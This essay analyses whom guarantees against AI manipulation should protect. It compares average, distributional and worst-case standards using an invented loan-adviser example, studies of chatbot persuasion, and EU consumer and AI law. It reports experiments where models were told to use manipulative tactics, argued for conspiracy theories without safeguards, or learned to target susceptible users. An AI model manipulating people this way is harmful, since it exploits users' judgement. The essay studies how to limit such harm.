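# Whom a guarantee against AI manipulation should protect: average users, populations and the most susceptible person

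## What a guarantee against manipulation says, and where the user comes in

Manipulation is influence that changes what a person believes or chooses by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. Persuasion offers the person reasons and leaves them to judge. A salesman who sets out the terms of a loan is persuading the customer. If he invents a deadline so that the customer signs before reading the terms, he is manipulating them. Conversational AI systems can do either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies in which products built to maximise engagement fostered psychological dependence or encouraged dangerous acts.

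A manipulation guarantee is a stated limit, backed by proof or evidence, on how much manipulative harm a system does to its users. The same message from a system can leave one person unmoved and push another into a bad decision, so the limit is unclear until someone specifies which users it covers.

### The tactic and the result

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main attempts and finds problems with each. Some writers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, usually because it is hidden. That fits subliminal advertising but not nagging, which people notice. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would also count graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for an interview as manipulation. Others treat manipulation as trickery, where the manipulator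 induces a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to the facts, but peer pressure need not involve a trick. Still others treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers peer pressure but leaves out misdirection. The salesman's false deadline fits both of these last two definitions because it is both a trick and a form of pressure.

For a guarantee, it matters more where the harm lies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the tactics, because an attempt to subvert someone's judgement wrongs them even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest. *CogManip* (2026) tests for process harm by scoring chatbot output for 15 strategies, such as faking authority and flatly denying what the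 user has said. The EU's AI Act puts more weight on outcomes, and bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The evidence so far suggests that counting a model's manipulative tactics is not enough to tell how much it influences people. Akbulut and her co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read static cards. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics; in another they gave it a covert goal without that instruction. In the public-policy conversations, where they counted tactics, they found them in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses in the first condition and 8.8 per cent in the second. Yet they detected no significant difference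 between these conditions in how often people in the public-policy studies changed their beliefs or acted on them, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

These results have limits. The outcome measure doesn't distinguish people moved by manipulation from people moved by a good argument, and in finance and health the instructed model did better on at least one measure. Still, counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring what happens to people.

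A limit on tactics has the advantage that an inspector can check it by reading the text. Reading the text isn't enough to check a limit on outcomes, because the same sentence, "This loan suits you", may be sound advice to one borrower and ruinous to another. To bound the outcome, the inspector also needs an account of how the reader will respond.

### Where the human model sits

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for guarantees about AI systems, which shows where that account belongs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Formally, the specification gives each pair of a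 policy (the system's rule for choosing what to do next) and a world model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the score falls in an agreed range.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only the relation between inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation, so a formal rule against harmful advice needs a detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that requires determining what a neural network believes, which is also difficult.

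When an adviser acts only by talking, its world model mainly has to be accurate about the listener. The part of the world model that covers the listener is called the human model. It is a mathematical description of how a person's beliefs or choices respond to a message, given the person's state. State matters because a borrower who ignores a sales pitch in March may give in to the same pitch in April, after losing a job.

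Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose instead to assign each human a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and to require the verifier to check the specification against every behaviour in the set. The model class extends this idea and is the set of human models for which a guarantee has to hold. A larger class gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer systems can meet it.

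A proof cannot protect anyone the modeller leaves out. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that safety calculations in general presuppose a world model that already contains the relevant stakeholders, options and consequences. If no model in the class resembles a bereaved pensioner at two in the morning, even a flawless proof does not show the developer whether she is protected.

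### Added harm and the baseline

Harm needs a comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure it against what would have happened had the agent taken some default action instead. If a person ends up with utility U (a number for how well off they are) and would have had U* under the default, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U* − U).

Richens and his co-authors motivate the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but under the second, 10 per cent of patients die who would have lived untreated, and under the first none do. The definition captures this difference because the zero in the formula stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.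 They prove that the change in expected utility equals expected benefit minus expected harm. The kind of guarantee at issue here limits only the expected harm.

For an AI adviser, the default action, or baseline, is what the user would have received instead of the message, such as silence or a neutral fact sheet. Added harm is the harm a message does to a person beyond what the baseline would have done. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest added harm the guarantee allows.

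Choosing the baseline is difficult. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate harm rates of 16 and 20 per cent for the same two treatments that Richens and colleagues rated at 0 and 10. The rates differ partly because Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare each treatment with the other as well as with doing nothing, and some patients who die under the first treatment would have lived under the second. They also count an outcome as harmful only if it falls below a default level of utility, which the modeller has to supply. The same problem arises with advice, since an adviser who withholds a useful recommendation harms nobody if the baseline is silence, but may do a good deal of harm if it is the best advice available.

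Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find serious problems with the simplest baseline, the person's beliefs before the conversation. People change without being manipulated, and a good news service ought to change what its readers believe. The obvious alternative is to ask how people would have changed without the system, but "without the system" could mean with a rival's product, a random feed or no platform.

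Measured effects also depend on what the model is compared with. In the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the static cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed weak by comparison.

### One inequality, several standards

Write m for a message, h for a human model, and D(m, h) for the added harm of m to a person whom h describes. A manipulation guarantee then has the form

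D(m, h) ≤ ε, for … which h?

For a system that holds long conversations, m stands for its whole policy, because a series of small pushes can achieve what no single message could. The leading answers to whom the guarantee should protect differ only in how they fill the blank.

| Standard | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Average | The mean of D(m, h) over all users is at most ε (or D(m, h) ≤ ε for one typical user) |
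| Distributional, by share | D(m, h) ≤ ε for at least a stated share of users |
| Distributional, by worst-off share | The mean of D(m, h) over the worst-off share of users is at most ε |
| Distributional, by group | The mean of D(m, h) within each named group is at most ε |
| Worst-case | D(m, h) ≤ ε for every h in the model class |

The measure of harm, the baseline and the tolerance can stay the same from row to row. The rows differ in their quantifier over people, a term used loosely here to include "on average". Under a user-fitted standard, the guarantee instead covers the particular user the system is dealing with, judged from what the system knows about them.

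Each standard allows a set of messages or policies, called its permissible set. If the model class contains a model of every actual user, any message that passes the worst-case standard also passes every other standard in the table, but a message that passes one of the others may fail the worst-case standard. A wide enough class may contain someone whom almost any influential message would harm, in which case the worst-case standard would rule out almost all influential messages.

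The definition of harm does not determine which row to pick. Beckers and colleagues treat adding up harm across people as a separate step from measuring it, and they show that a simple sum can mislead. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies differently if one spread the harm at random and the other concentrated it on a single identifiable group.

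### Variation is not uncertainty

The model class can contain many human models because people differ and because researchers do not know which model is right. Risk assessors, who set limits on exposure to chemicals, have long distinguished between these two reasons. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines variability as real differences in the thing measured, and uncertainty as a lack of data or understanding. More data can reduce uncertainty but only helps describe variability. Accurately weighing everyone in a town, for example, reduces uncertainty about their weights but leaves the differences between them. The guide also separates differences between people from changes in one person over time, and a human model needs to represent both.

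Knowing that a message harms 3 per cent of people is different from having a 3 per cent credence, or degree of belief, that it harms everyone. If researchers know that a message badly harms 3 per cent of people and leaves the rest unaffected, sending it to 1,000 users will harm about 30 of them, and sending it to another 1,000 will harm about 30 more. If they instead have a 3 per cent credence in a theory on which the message harms everybody, and otherwise think it harmless, the expected number of victims per 1,000 users is also 30, but most likely nobody will be harmed, and there is a small chance that all 1,000 will be.

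The two cases call for different responses, though. Further research could at best identify who the 30 are in the first case, but it could confirm or refute the theory in the second. Adopting a standard that allows harm to 3 per cent of users means accepting the first case, but it does not justify accepting the second, where the limit might fail for everyone at once.

A credence about one user can match a share of the population. If 3 per cent of people are highly susceptible and nothing is known about the next user, it is reasonable to have a 3 per cent credence that this user is one of them. Over thousands of such users, the law of large numbers implies that about 3 per cent will be highly susceptible.

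A developer therefore has to make two independent choices about a guarantee, namely how it handles variation among users and how it handles ignorance about which theory of human behaviour is right. One developer could average over users but require the average to stay within ε on every theory that the evidence leaves open. Another could protect every user, but only according to the theory that the developer thinks most likely. If that theory is wrong, the second guarantee may protect nobody, even though it sounds stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues are being cautious about ignorance when they ask the verifier to check every behaviour in a set. Whether to be equally cautious about variation among users needs a separate argument.

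The chance that the world model is wrong somewhere also grows over a conversation. In a simple case that they work through, the chance of an error at each step is at most some fixed probability. If that probability is 1 per cent, a property proved for 20 steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent.

Risk assessors also have to decide how to handle the variation they find. The techniques that the EPA guide takes from a 1994 report by the US National Research Council include using an average, using a maximum or minimum, splitting the population into categories, and computing the whole distribution of risk. These four correspond fairly closely to the rows of the table above. The guide warns that an average may describe nobody when people fall into two distinct groups.

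### A loan adviser with 1,000 users

This example and its numbers are invented. An AI loan adviser serves 1,000 users, of whom 900 are ordinary borrowers, 90 are inexperienced and 10 are in acute distress. It can send one of three messages. Message A, the baseline, is a neutral fact sheet. Message B is a reasoned recommendation. Message C is B plus a false deadline. Added harm is the rise, compared with A, in the chance that a user takes a loan they would reject on reflection. The tolerance for added harm is 0.05, or five extra such loans per hundred users.

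| Type of user | Number | Added harm of A | Added harm of B | Added harm of C | Benefit of B: rise in the chance of finding a cheaper loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Inexperienced | 90 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| In acute distress | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | none |

The example assumes that neither B nor C steers anyone away from a bad loan they would have taken after reading the fact sheet. The rise in the chance of a bad loan then equals harm as Richens and colleagues define it, with each bad loan counting as one unit. B's benefit is listed in a separate column and does not offset the harm.

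The table also shows the difference between susceptibility and vulnerability, which are easily confused. Susceptibility is how much a given message changes a given person's beliefs or choices. Vulnerability is a person's susceptibility, in a particular state and situation, to changes that harm them. Ordinary users are quite susceptible to B, since nearly a third of them find a cheaper loan because of it, but they are hardly vulnerable to it. Users in distress are vulnerable to B and far more vulnerable to C.

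False urgency is one of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, so C does process harm to all 1,000 users, including the many whose decisions it never changes. B contains no such tactic, and an inspector who read only the text would pass it, but it leads a fifth of the users in distress to take a loan that they would reject on reflection. It is debatable whether that harm is "manipulative". A limit on added harm counts it either way, which makes such a limit wider than most philosophers' definitions of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues warn against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that chooses a pupil's next maths exercise, for example, is useful only because it changes what the pupil believes.

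The rows describe states as much as kinds of people, so an ordinary borrower can be in the bottom row a month later. The example treats the harm figures as known exactly, so the table shows variation among users but no uncertainty about the human models. The adviser may still not know which row a user belongs to. Before a new user types anything, the chance that they are in acute distress is one in a hundred.

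## The case for a guarantee set for the average person

The developer of the loan adviser cannot tell which users are in distress, but can work out how much harm each message does across all 1,000 of them. Under the average standard, that is enough. For the two messages that go beyond the fact sheet, the averages are

B: (900 × 0.01 + 90 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.0137

C: (900 × 0.02 + 90 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.0385

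Both are below the tolerance of 0.05, so the average standard allows both, even though C contains a false deadline.

The case for the standard rests on messages like B. Suppose the developer adopts a stricter rule that B fails because of its effect on users in distress, so the adviser sends everyone the fact sheet instead. Per 1,000 users, this prevents an expected 13.7 bad loans, but 297 fewer users find a cheaper loan, or 30 per cent of the 990 who could have benefited. Users lose nearly 22 better choices for each bad loan avoided. Only 2 of the 13.7 bad loans would have gone to users in distress, the one group for whom B exceeds the tolerance.

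Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much users stand to gain or lose. If a cheaper loan saves someone £200 and a bad loan costs £2,000, the stricter rule costs users £59,400 and saves them £27,400. If a bad loan costs £10,000, the rule saves them £137,000 and is well worth having. The average standard isn't enough to decide whether the stricter rule is worthwhile, because it limits harm without counting benefits.

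### One public rule and one measurable number

A limit on average harm is a single rule that everyone can know in advance. A developer can test a system against it before release, customers can read it, and competitors face the same one. If the limit depended on each user, an AI adviser would need facts about the user that it often has no way of knowing before it could say "This loan suits you." A limit on average harm gives the adviser no reason to probe users for signs of grief or debt.

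A guarantee about the average effect is much easier to test than one about each individual, because randomised trials estimate average effects. Researchers randomly assign people to receive either the message or the baseline. This makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the message's average effect. Nobody receives both, so the trial can't show what the message did to any particular person.

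Even so, a trial measures the net change in bad loans rather than the average added harm, because harm as Richens and colleagues define it does not let one person's gain cancel another's loss. Suppose that 4 per cent of users take a bad loan after reading the fact sheet and 5.37 per cent do so after B. If B never steers anyone away from a bad loan, as the example assumes, the average added harm is the difference, 0.0137. But B might have steered all of the original 4 per cent away from bad loans and led a different 5.37 per cent into them. The trial figures would be the same, but the added harm would be 0.0537, which is over the tolerance. A trial therefore sets only a minimum for average harm. To set a useful maximum, the developer also needs reason to think that the message steers few people away from bad loans while leading others into them.

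### The average consumer in EU law

European consumer law has long relied on an average-consumer standard. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort, or are likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) trace the idea to a 1979 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice preferred informing consumers to banning practices.

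Under the directive's preamble, national courts judge how the average consumer would typically react, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account, rather than applying a statistical test. A survey showing that most borrowers misread a clause would be useful evidence, but it would not decide the case. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the Compass Banca judgment, argues that judges are really answering the normative question of how much protection consumers ought to have. Part of the answer is that people must take some care of themselves, so a practice that distorts only the behaviour of a "very credulous or naïve" consumer is not unfair by this test.

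Critics have long complained that real people are less rational than the average consumer assumed in EU law, and an Italian court put this complaint to the Court of Justice in *Compass Banca*. Between 2015 and 2018, Compass Banca offered people taking out personal loans an insurance policy covering events unrelated to the loan. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time. The Italian competition authority thought this presentation, or "framing", led people to believe they could not have one without the other. It wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank refused, and the authority fined it €4.7 million.

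The Italian court asked whether the average consumer should still be understood as the perfectly rational *homo economicus* of neoclassical economics or as someone with bounded rationality, who takes in only part of the information and is swayed by how it is presented. Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, advised the Court of Justice that the concept of the average consumer was flexible enough to include people with bounded rationality in some situations.

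In November 2024 the Court ruled that the definition does not exclude the influence of cognitive biases. It added that the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. It must be shown that, in the specific situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably well-informed and circumspect person. The Court also held that offering the loan and the insurance together is not always aggressive, because it need not involve pressure, though it could be misleading. Once an authority has established that a trader's practice is unfair, it may order a cooling-off period if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

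Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious update and think the threshold for proving unfairness remains high. But the judgment brings the average consumer closer to the people actually affected. When discussing whether the offer was misleading, the Court noted that loan applicants are normally in need, that the contracts were complex and that customers had little time to decide. A court that follows this approach would picture a reasonable person who needs money soon, which sets a more demanding test for a lender than picturing one who is in no hurry. Separate rules cover vulnerable groups, and a future Digital Fairness Act may extend protection online.

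EU law shows that a public rule built around one hypothetical person can work across many countries and products. It is weaker evidence that such a rule is measurable. An experiment might show that a sales pitch causes an average added harm of 0.04, and a judge might still decide that a reasonably careful person would have seen through it. A developer therefore has to say whether its guarantee covers the mean harm to its actual users, which an experiment can estimate, or the harm to a reasonable person, whose reactions someone has to judge.

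### What people can gain from being influenced

The 297 better choices in the loan example are invented, but experiments on conspiracy theories provide real evidence that an AI system can change people's minds for the better. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of two three-round conversations with the model. In one, which took about eight minutes, the model tried to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. In the other, it discussed an unrelated topic.

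Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who did not, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. Average belief also fell in every subgroup they estimated, including people who called the theory extremely important to them.

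Those figures predate a correction. In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they screened participants and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data and still reported a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months, with 2,044 people in the main analyses. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

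Later trials mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested theories about COVID-19 and found that belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group. One extra person moved from belief to scepticism for every nine who had the conversation. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 US election, and found that belief fell most among the firmest believers.

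*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to comparing message B with a fact sheet. Its experiments were run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a large language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points relative to an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points relative to a static list of the known facts. So an adviser limited to fact sheets would have given up most of the benefit.

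The evidence on lasting effects was weaker here. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had discussed their theory were less inclined to believe that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though belief in conspiracies in general was about 3 points lower. In both follow-ups, the researchers asked about different theories from those people had discussed, so the results depend on whether the effect spreads to other theories as well as whether it lasts.

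Why people changed their minds matters for the average standard. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. This made no significant difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the evidence in the messages changed people's minds. Ballot and colleagues, however, found that belief fell nearly twice as far when people thought the chatbot was human. Evidence seems to explain much of the change, but on health at least, people also respond to who they think is speaking.

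In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for it or against it. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. People who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. The participants could evidently follow an argument, but they could not check during the conversation whether the facts in it were true.

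### The argument from paternalism

Besides counting lost benefits, a defender of the average standard can object that stricter rules treat adults like children. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Competent adults have the right to make decisions that mainly affect themselves, including risky ones.
2. To make those decisions well, they need access to other people's reasons and recommendations.
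3. A provider that withholds a sound recommendation in case someone acts on it badly puts its own judgement in place of the user's.
4. It may do that only if the user is unable to weigh the recommendation.
5. Most users can weigh a message like B.
6. An adviser that cannot tell its users apart can protect the few who cannot weigh B only by withholding it from everyone.
7. So a rule that protects those few wrongs most users.

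The fifth step has some support from the conspiracy trials, in which people gave up even cherished beliefs when shown good counter-evidence. But people whose beliefs shifted about as much in response to invented evidence were not weighing it successfully. Adults can make up their own minds if the adviser is honest, so the argument protects B but does nothing for C. Anyone who values a borrower's right to decide should object to a false deadline even if the borrower ignores it.

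The argument is weakest at the fourth step. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. An adviser that withholds B from an ordinary borrower to protect a borrower in distress restricts one person for the good of another, much as a speed limit slows careful drivers to protect pedestrians. The ordinary borrower may still object that this is unfair, which raises the question of how much some users should give up to keep others safe. Answering it requires comparing the 297 lost opportunities with the 13.7 bad loans, and the right to decide for oneself does not determine how to weigh them.

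The charge of paternalism does apply to the ten users in distress. B leads two of them to take a loan they would reject on reflection, and it does not harm the other eight. Being in distress does not make someone incompetent, and some of the eight might resent an adviser that assumed it did. But the eight gain nothing from B in the example, so withholding it does them little harm beyond the insult.

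The sixth step leaves out measures between sending B and withholding it. Hinrichs and De Hert cite a 2003 paper in which the economist Colin Camerer and others defend "asymmetric paternalism", rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and burden everyone else very little. For example, the loan adviser could send B to everyone but require a week's cooling-off period before anyone signs. Most of the 297 would still get their cheaper loan, and a user in distress would have time to think again. The wait would be a problem for anyone who needs the money at once, and the Italian authority included that urgent need in its description of the typical loan applicant.

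### The people an average leaves out

A message can badly hurt a small group and still meet a standard set for the average user. Suppose the group makes up a share s of all users and the message harms nobody else. The average harm across all users then stays within the tolerance ε as long as the average harm within the group is no more than ε/s. For the ten users in distress, ε/s is 0.05 divided by 0.01, or 5. Added harm in the example cannot exceed 1, so the average standard alone places no limit on what a message does to them. A message that led all ten into a bad loan would raise the average by only 0.01. The standard also places no limit on harm to any other group that makes up less than 5 per cent of users. A system that learned to single out its most susceptible users, as chatbots in one set of experiments did with a 2 per cent minority, could therefore stay within the tolerance.

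The average standard also permits judging harm for one typical user instead, which gives the other hundred users even less protection. C adds 0.02 of harm for an ordinary borrower, and its effects on those hundred users do not count.

Averages can also hide important differences even when no vulnerable group is being considered. In the experiment with the unguarded version of GPT-4o, arguments for and against a conspiracy theory moved people by similar amounts on average. But 16 per cent of those who heard the case against it moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

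One reply is to lower the tolerance to 0.02, so that B passes and C fails. That works for these numbers, but a message could still harm every member of any group smaller than 2 per cent. To keep the added harm to a 1 per cent group below 0.05 using the average alone, the developer would have to set the tolerance at 0.0005. The average harm of B is 27 times that, so no single tolerance for the average can both protect the ten users and allow B.

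A better reply is to ban certain tactics outright and apply the average standard to the rest. EU law already does this through an annex to the directive, which lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, however the average consumer would react. One of them is falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to rush the consumer into a decision. This would rule out C, and the ban takes nothing of value from anyone, because C without its false deadline is the same as B.

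Some experimental evidence suggests that banning false statements helps. Costello and colleagues instructed the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Part of this difference came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The instruction hardly changed the model's ability to argue people out of a theory. Belief in the promoted theories still rose, however, and a ban on false statements does not stop a model from selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

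This reply concedes that the average is not the right test for tactics, because a ban on false deadlines protects every user, however susceptible. The defender can say that honest users lose nothing when a lie is banned but lose a lot when a sound recommendation is. That is a reasonable distinction, but it does not reduce the harm done by honest messages. Message B contains no forbidden tactic and passes on average, yet it still leads two of the ten users in distress into a bad loan.

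The defender might propose letting those two cancel afterwards. Compass Banca offered to let customers cancel the insurance at any time and recover the unused premiums, and to contact them after seven days to check that they still wanted it. The Italian authority did not think this was enough. Even when cancellation works well, it suits harms that someone notices in time and can reverse, such as an unwanted loan. A person in acute distress may act on advice in ways that nobody can undo.

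## The case for a guarantee over the whole population, group by group

An average over all 1,000 users of the loan adviser dilutes the harm to the ten in distress. A distributional standard can give such a minority more weight without letting one extremely susceptible person's reactions determine what everyone else may hear. The developer can exempt a stated share of users and protect everyone else, average over only the worst-off users, or check each of several named groups separately.

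### Three formulas and the loan adviser

Let D₁ be the added harm that message m does to the most harmed of the N users, D₂ the added harm to the next most harmed, and so on. Let α be a share of the users and k = αN the number of people in that share.

A limit for a stated share exempts the k most harmed users and requires

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ ε.

Everyone further down the ranking is then within the tolerance too. Statisticians call this a quantile limit, and engineers call it a chance constraint because a randomly chosen user has at least a 1 − α chance of being within the tolerance.

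If the developer exempts the worst 1 per cent, this excludes the ten users in distress, and the next person in the ranking is an inexperienced borrower. The added harm to that borrower is 0.03 under the recommendation, B, and 0.15 under C, which adds the false deadline, so only B is within the tolerance of 0.05. If the developer exempts the worst 10 per cent instead, this also excludes the inexperienced borrowers. The added harm to the next person is then 0.01 under B and 0.02 under C, so both messages pass.

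A quantile limit places no cap on harm to the exempt users. B would still pass with 1 per cent exempt if it led all ten people in distress into a bad loan. Averaging over the worst-off share closes that gap:

(D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ) / k ≤ ε.

In finance this average is called conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, adopted it in place of a quantile in its market-risk rules, because a quantile ignores how large the losses beyond it are. For the worst-off tenth of the loan adviser's users, it comes to

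B: (10 × 0.20 + 90 × 0.03) / 100 = 0.047

C: (10 × 0.70 + 90 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.205

B passes narrowly and C fails. Averaged over the worst-off 1 per cent, B's harm is 0.20, so B fails too. B passes only if the worst-off share contains at least 85 people.

This limit also protects groups that nobody has named. No set of 100 users can have a higher average harm than the 100 most harmed, so a limit on the worst-off tenth covers every group that makes up at least a tenth of users. For a smaller group with share s, the average harm can reach εα/s. For the ten users in distress, that is 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 0.5, so half of them could end up with a bad loan if the message harmed nobody else. This is loose, but the limit on the overall average didn't protect them at all.

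The remaining form names its groups in advance and requires

mean of D(m, h) over the users in g ≤ ε, for every named group g.

This guarantee uses an average within each group and a worst-case rule across groups, so a good result for one group cannot make up for a bad result in another. If the groups are the three types of borrower, B fails because its average among users in distress is 0.20, even though there are only ten of them.

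| Limit | Added harm of B | Added harm of C |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% exempt | 0.01, passes | 0.02, passes |
| Worst 1% exempt | 0.03, passes | 0.15, fails |
| Average over worst-off 10% | 0.047, passes | 0.205, fails |
| Average over worst-off 1% | 0.20, fails | 0.70, fails |
| Each of the three types (worst result) | 0.20, fails | 0.70, fails |

Two of the five limits allow B and rule out C, without any separate ban on false deadlines. The 297 users who would find a cheaper loan through B still find it. Lowering the tolerance on the overall average to 0.02 would also allow B and rule out C, but a message could then harm every inexperienced borrower by 0.22 and still pass. A limit that exempts only the worst 1 per cent would rule out any message that harmed all of these borrowers by more than 0.05.

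A distributional limit also makes the developer state openly how many people the guarantee leaves out. If the developer says that up to 1 per cent of users may suffer more harm than the limit, people can dispute that claim. A customer who reads only that the average harm is below 0.05 can't tell who bears it.

### Groups in European law

EU consumer law uses the average consumer only as its default standard. Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect, courts judge the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. This test resembles the group-wise formula, but it uses a hypothetical typical member instead of a measured mean.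 A practice that harms only the most credulous people in a vulnerable group could still pass.

The EU's AI Act uses groups differently, to determine whose vulnerabilities count. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The test doesn't refer to an average member of the group, and significant harm to one person in it can be enough. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

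In non-binding guidelines published that same month, the European Commission says the ban's reference to age covers both childhood and old age. A social or economic situation can be temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but loneliness does not qualify because anybody can experience it. A borrower who has just lost a job would therefore belong to a protected group, but a lonely borrower with a steady income would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), the general ban on harmful manipulative techniques. That ban protects everyone but requires proof that the system used such a technique.

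The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. It also considers whether small harms add up. It notes that a risk acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for children and other vulnerable people. These criteria don't yield a number like ε. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, stresses in its guidance page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

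The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission says in the explanatory memorandum that the proposal keeps the directive's substance, including the general ban on unfair practices. The proposal still distinguishes average from vulnerable consumers, but it changes who counts as vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) refers to disability, age, credulity or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

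That wording could cover acute distress. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and two other academics (2026) read it as recognising that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not just from categories such as age and disability. The threshold of gravity could still exclude a borrower who is just tired or short of money this month. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, lists exhaustion, financial pressure, loneliness and emotional distress as states that can change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

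Other articles in the proposal protect named groups directly. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if the trader has the same certainty that the consumer is a minor. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes.

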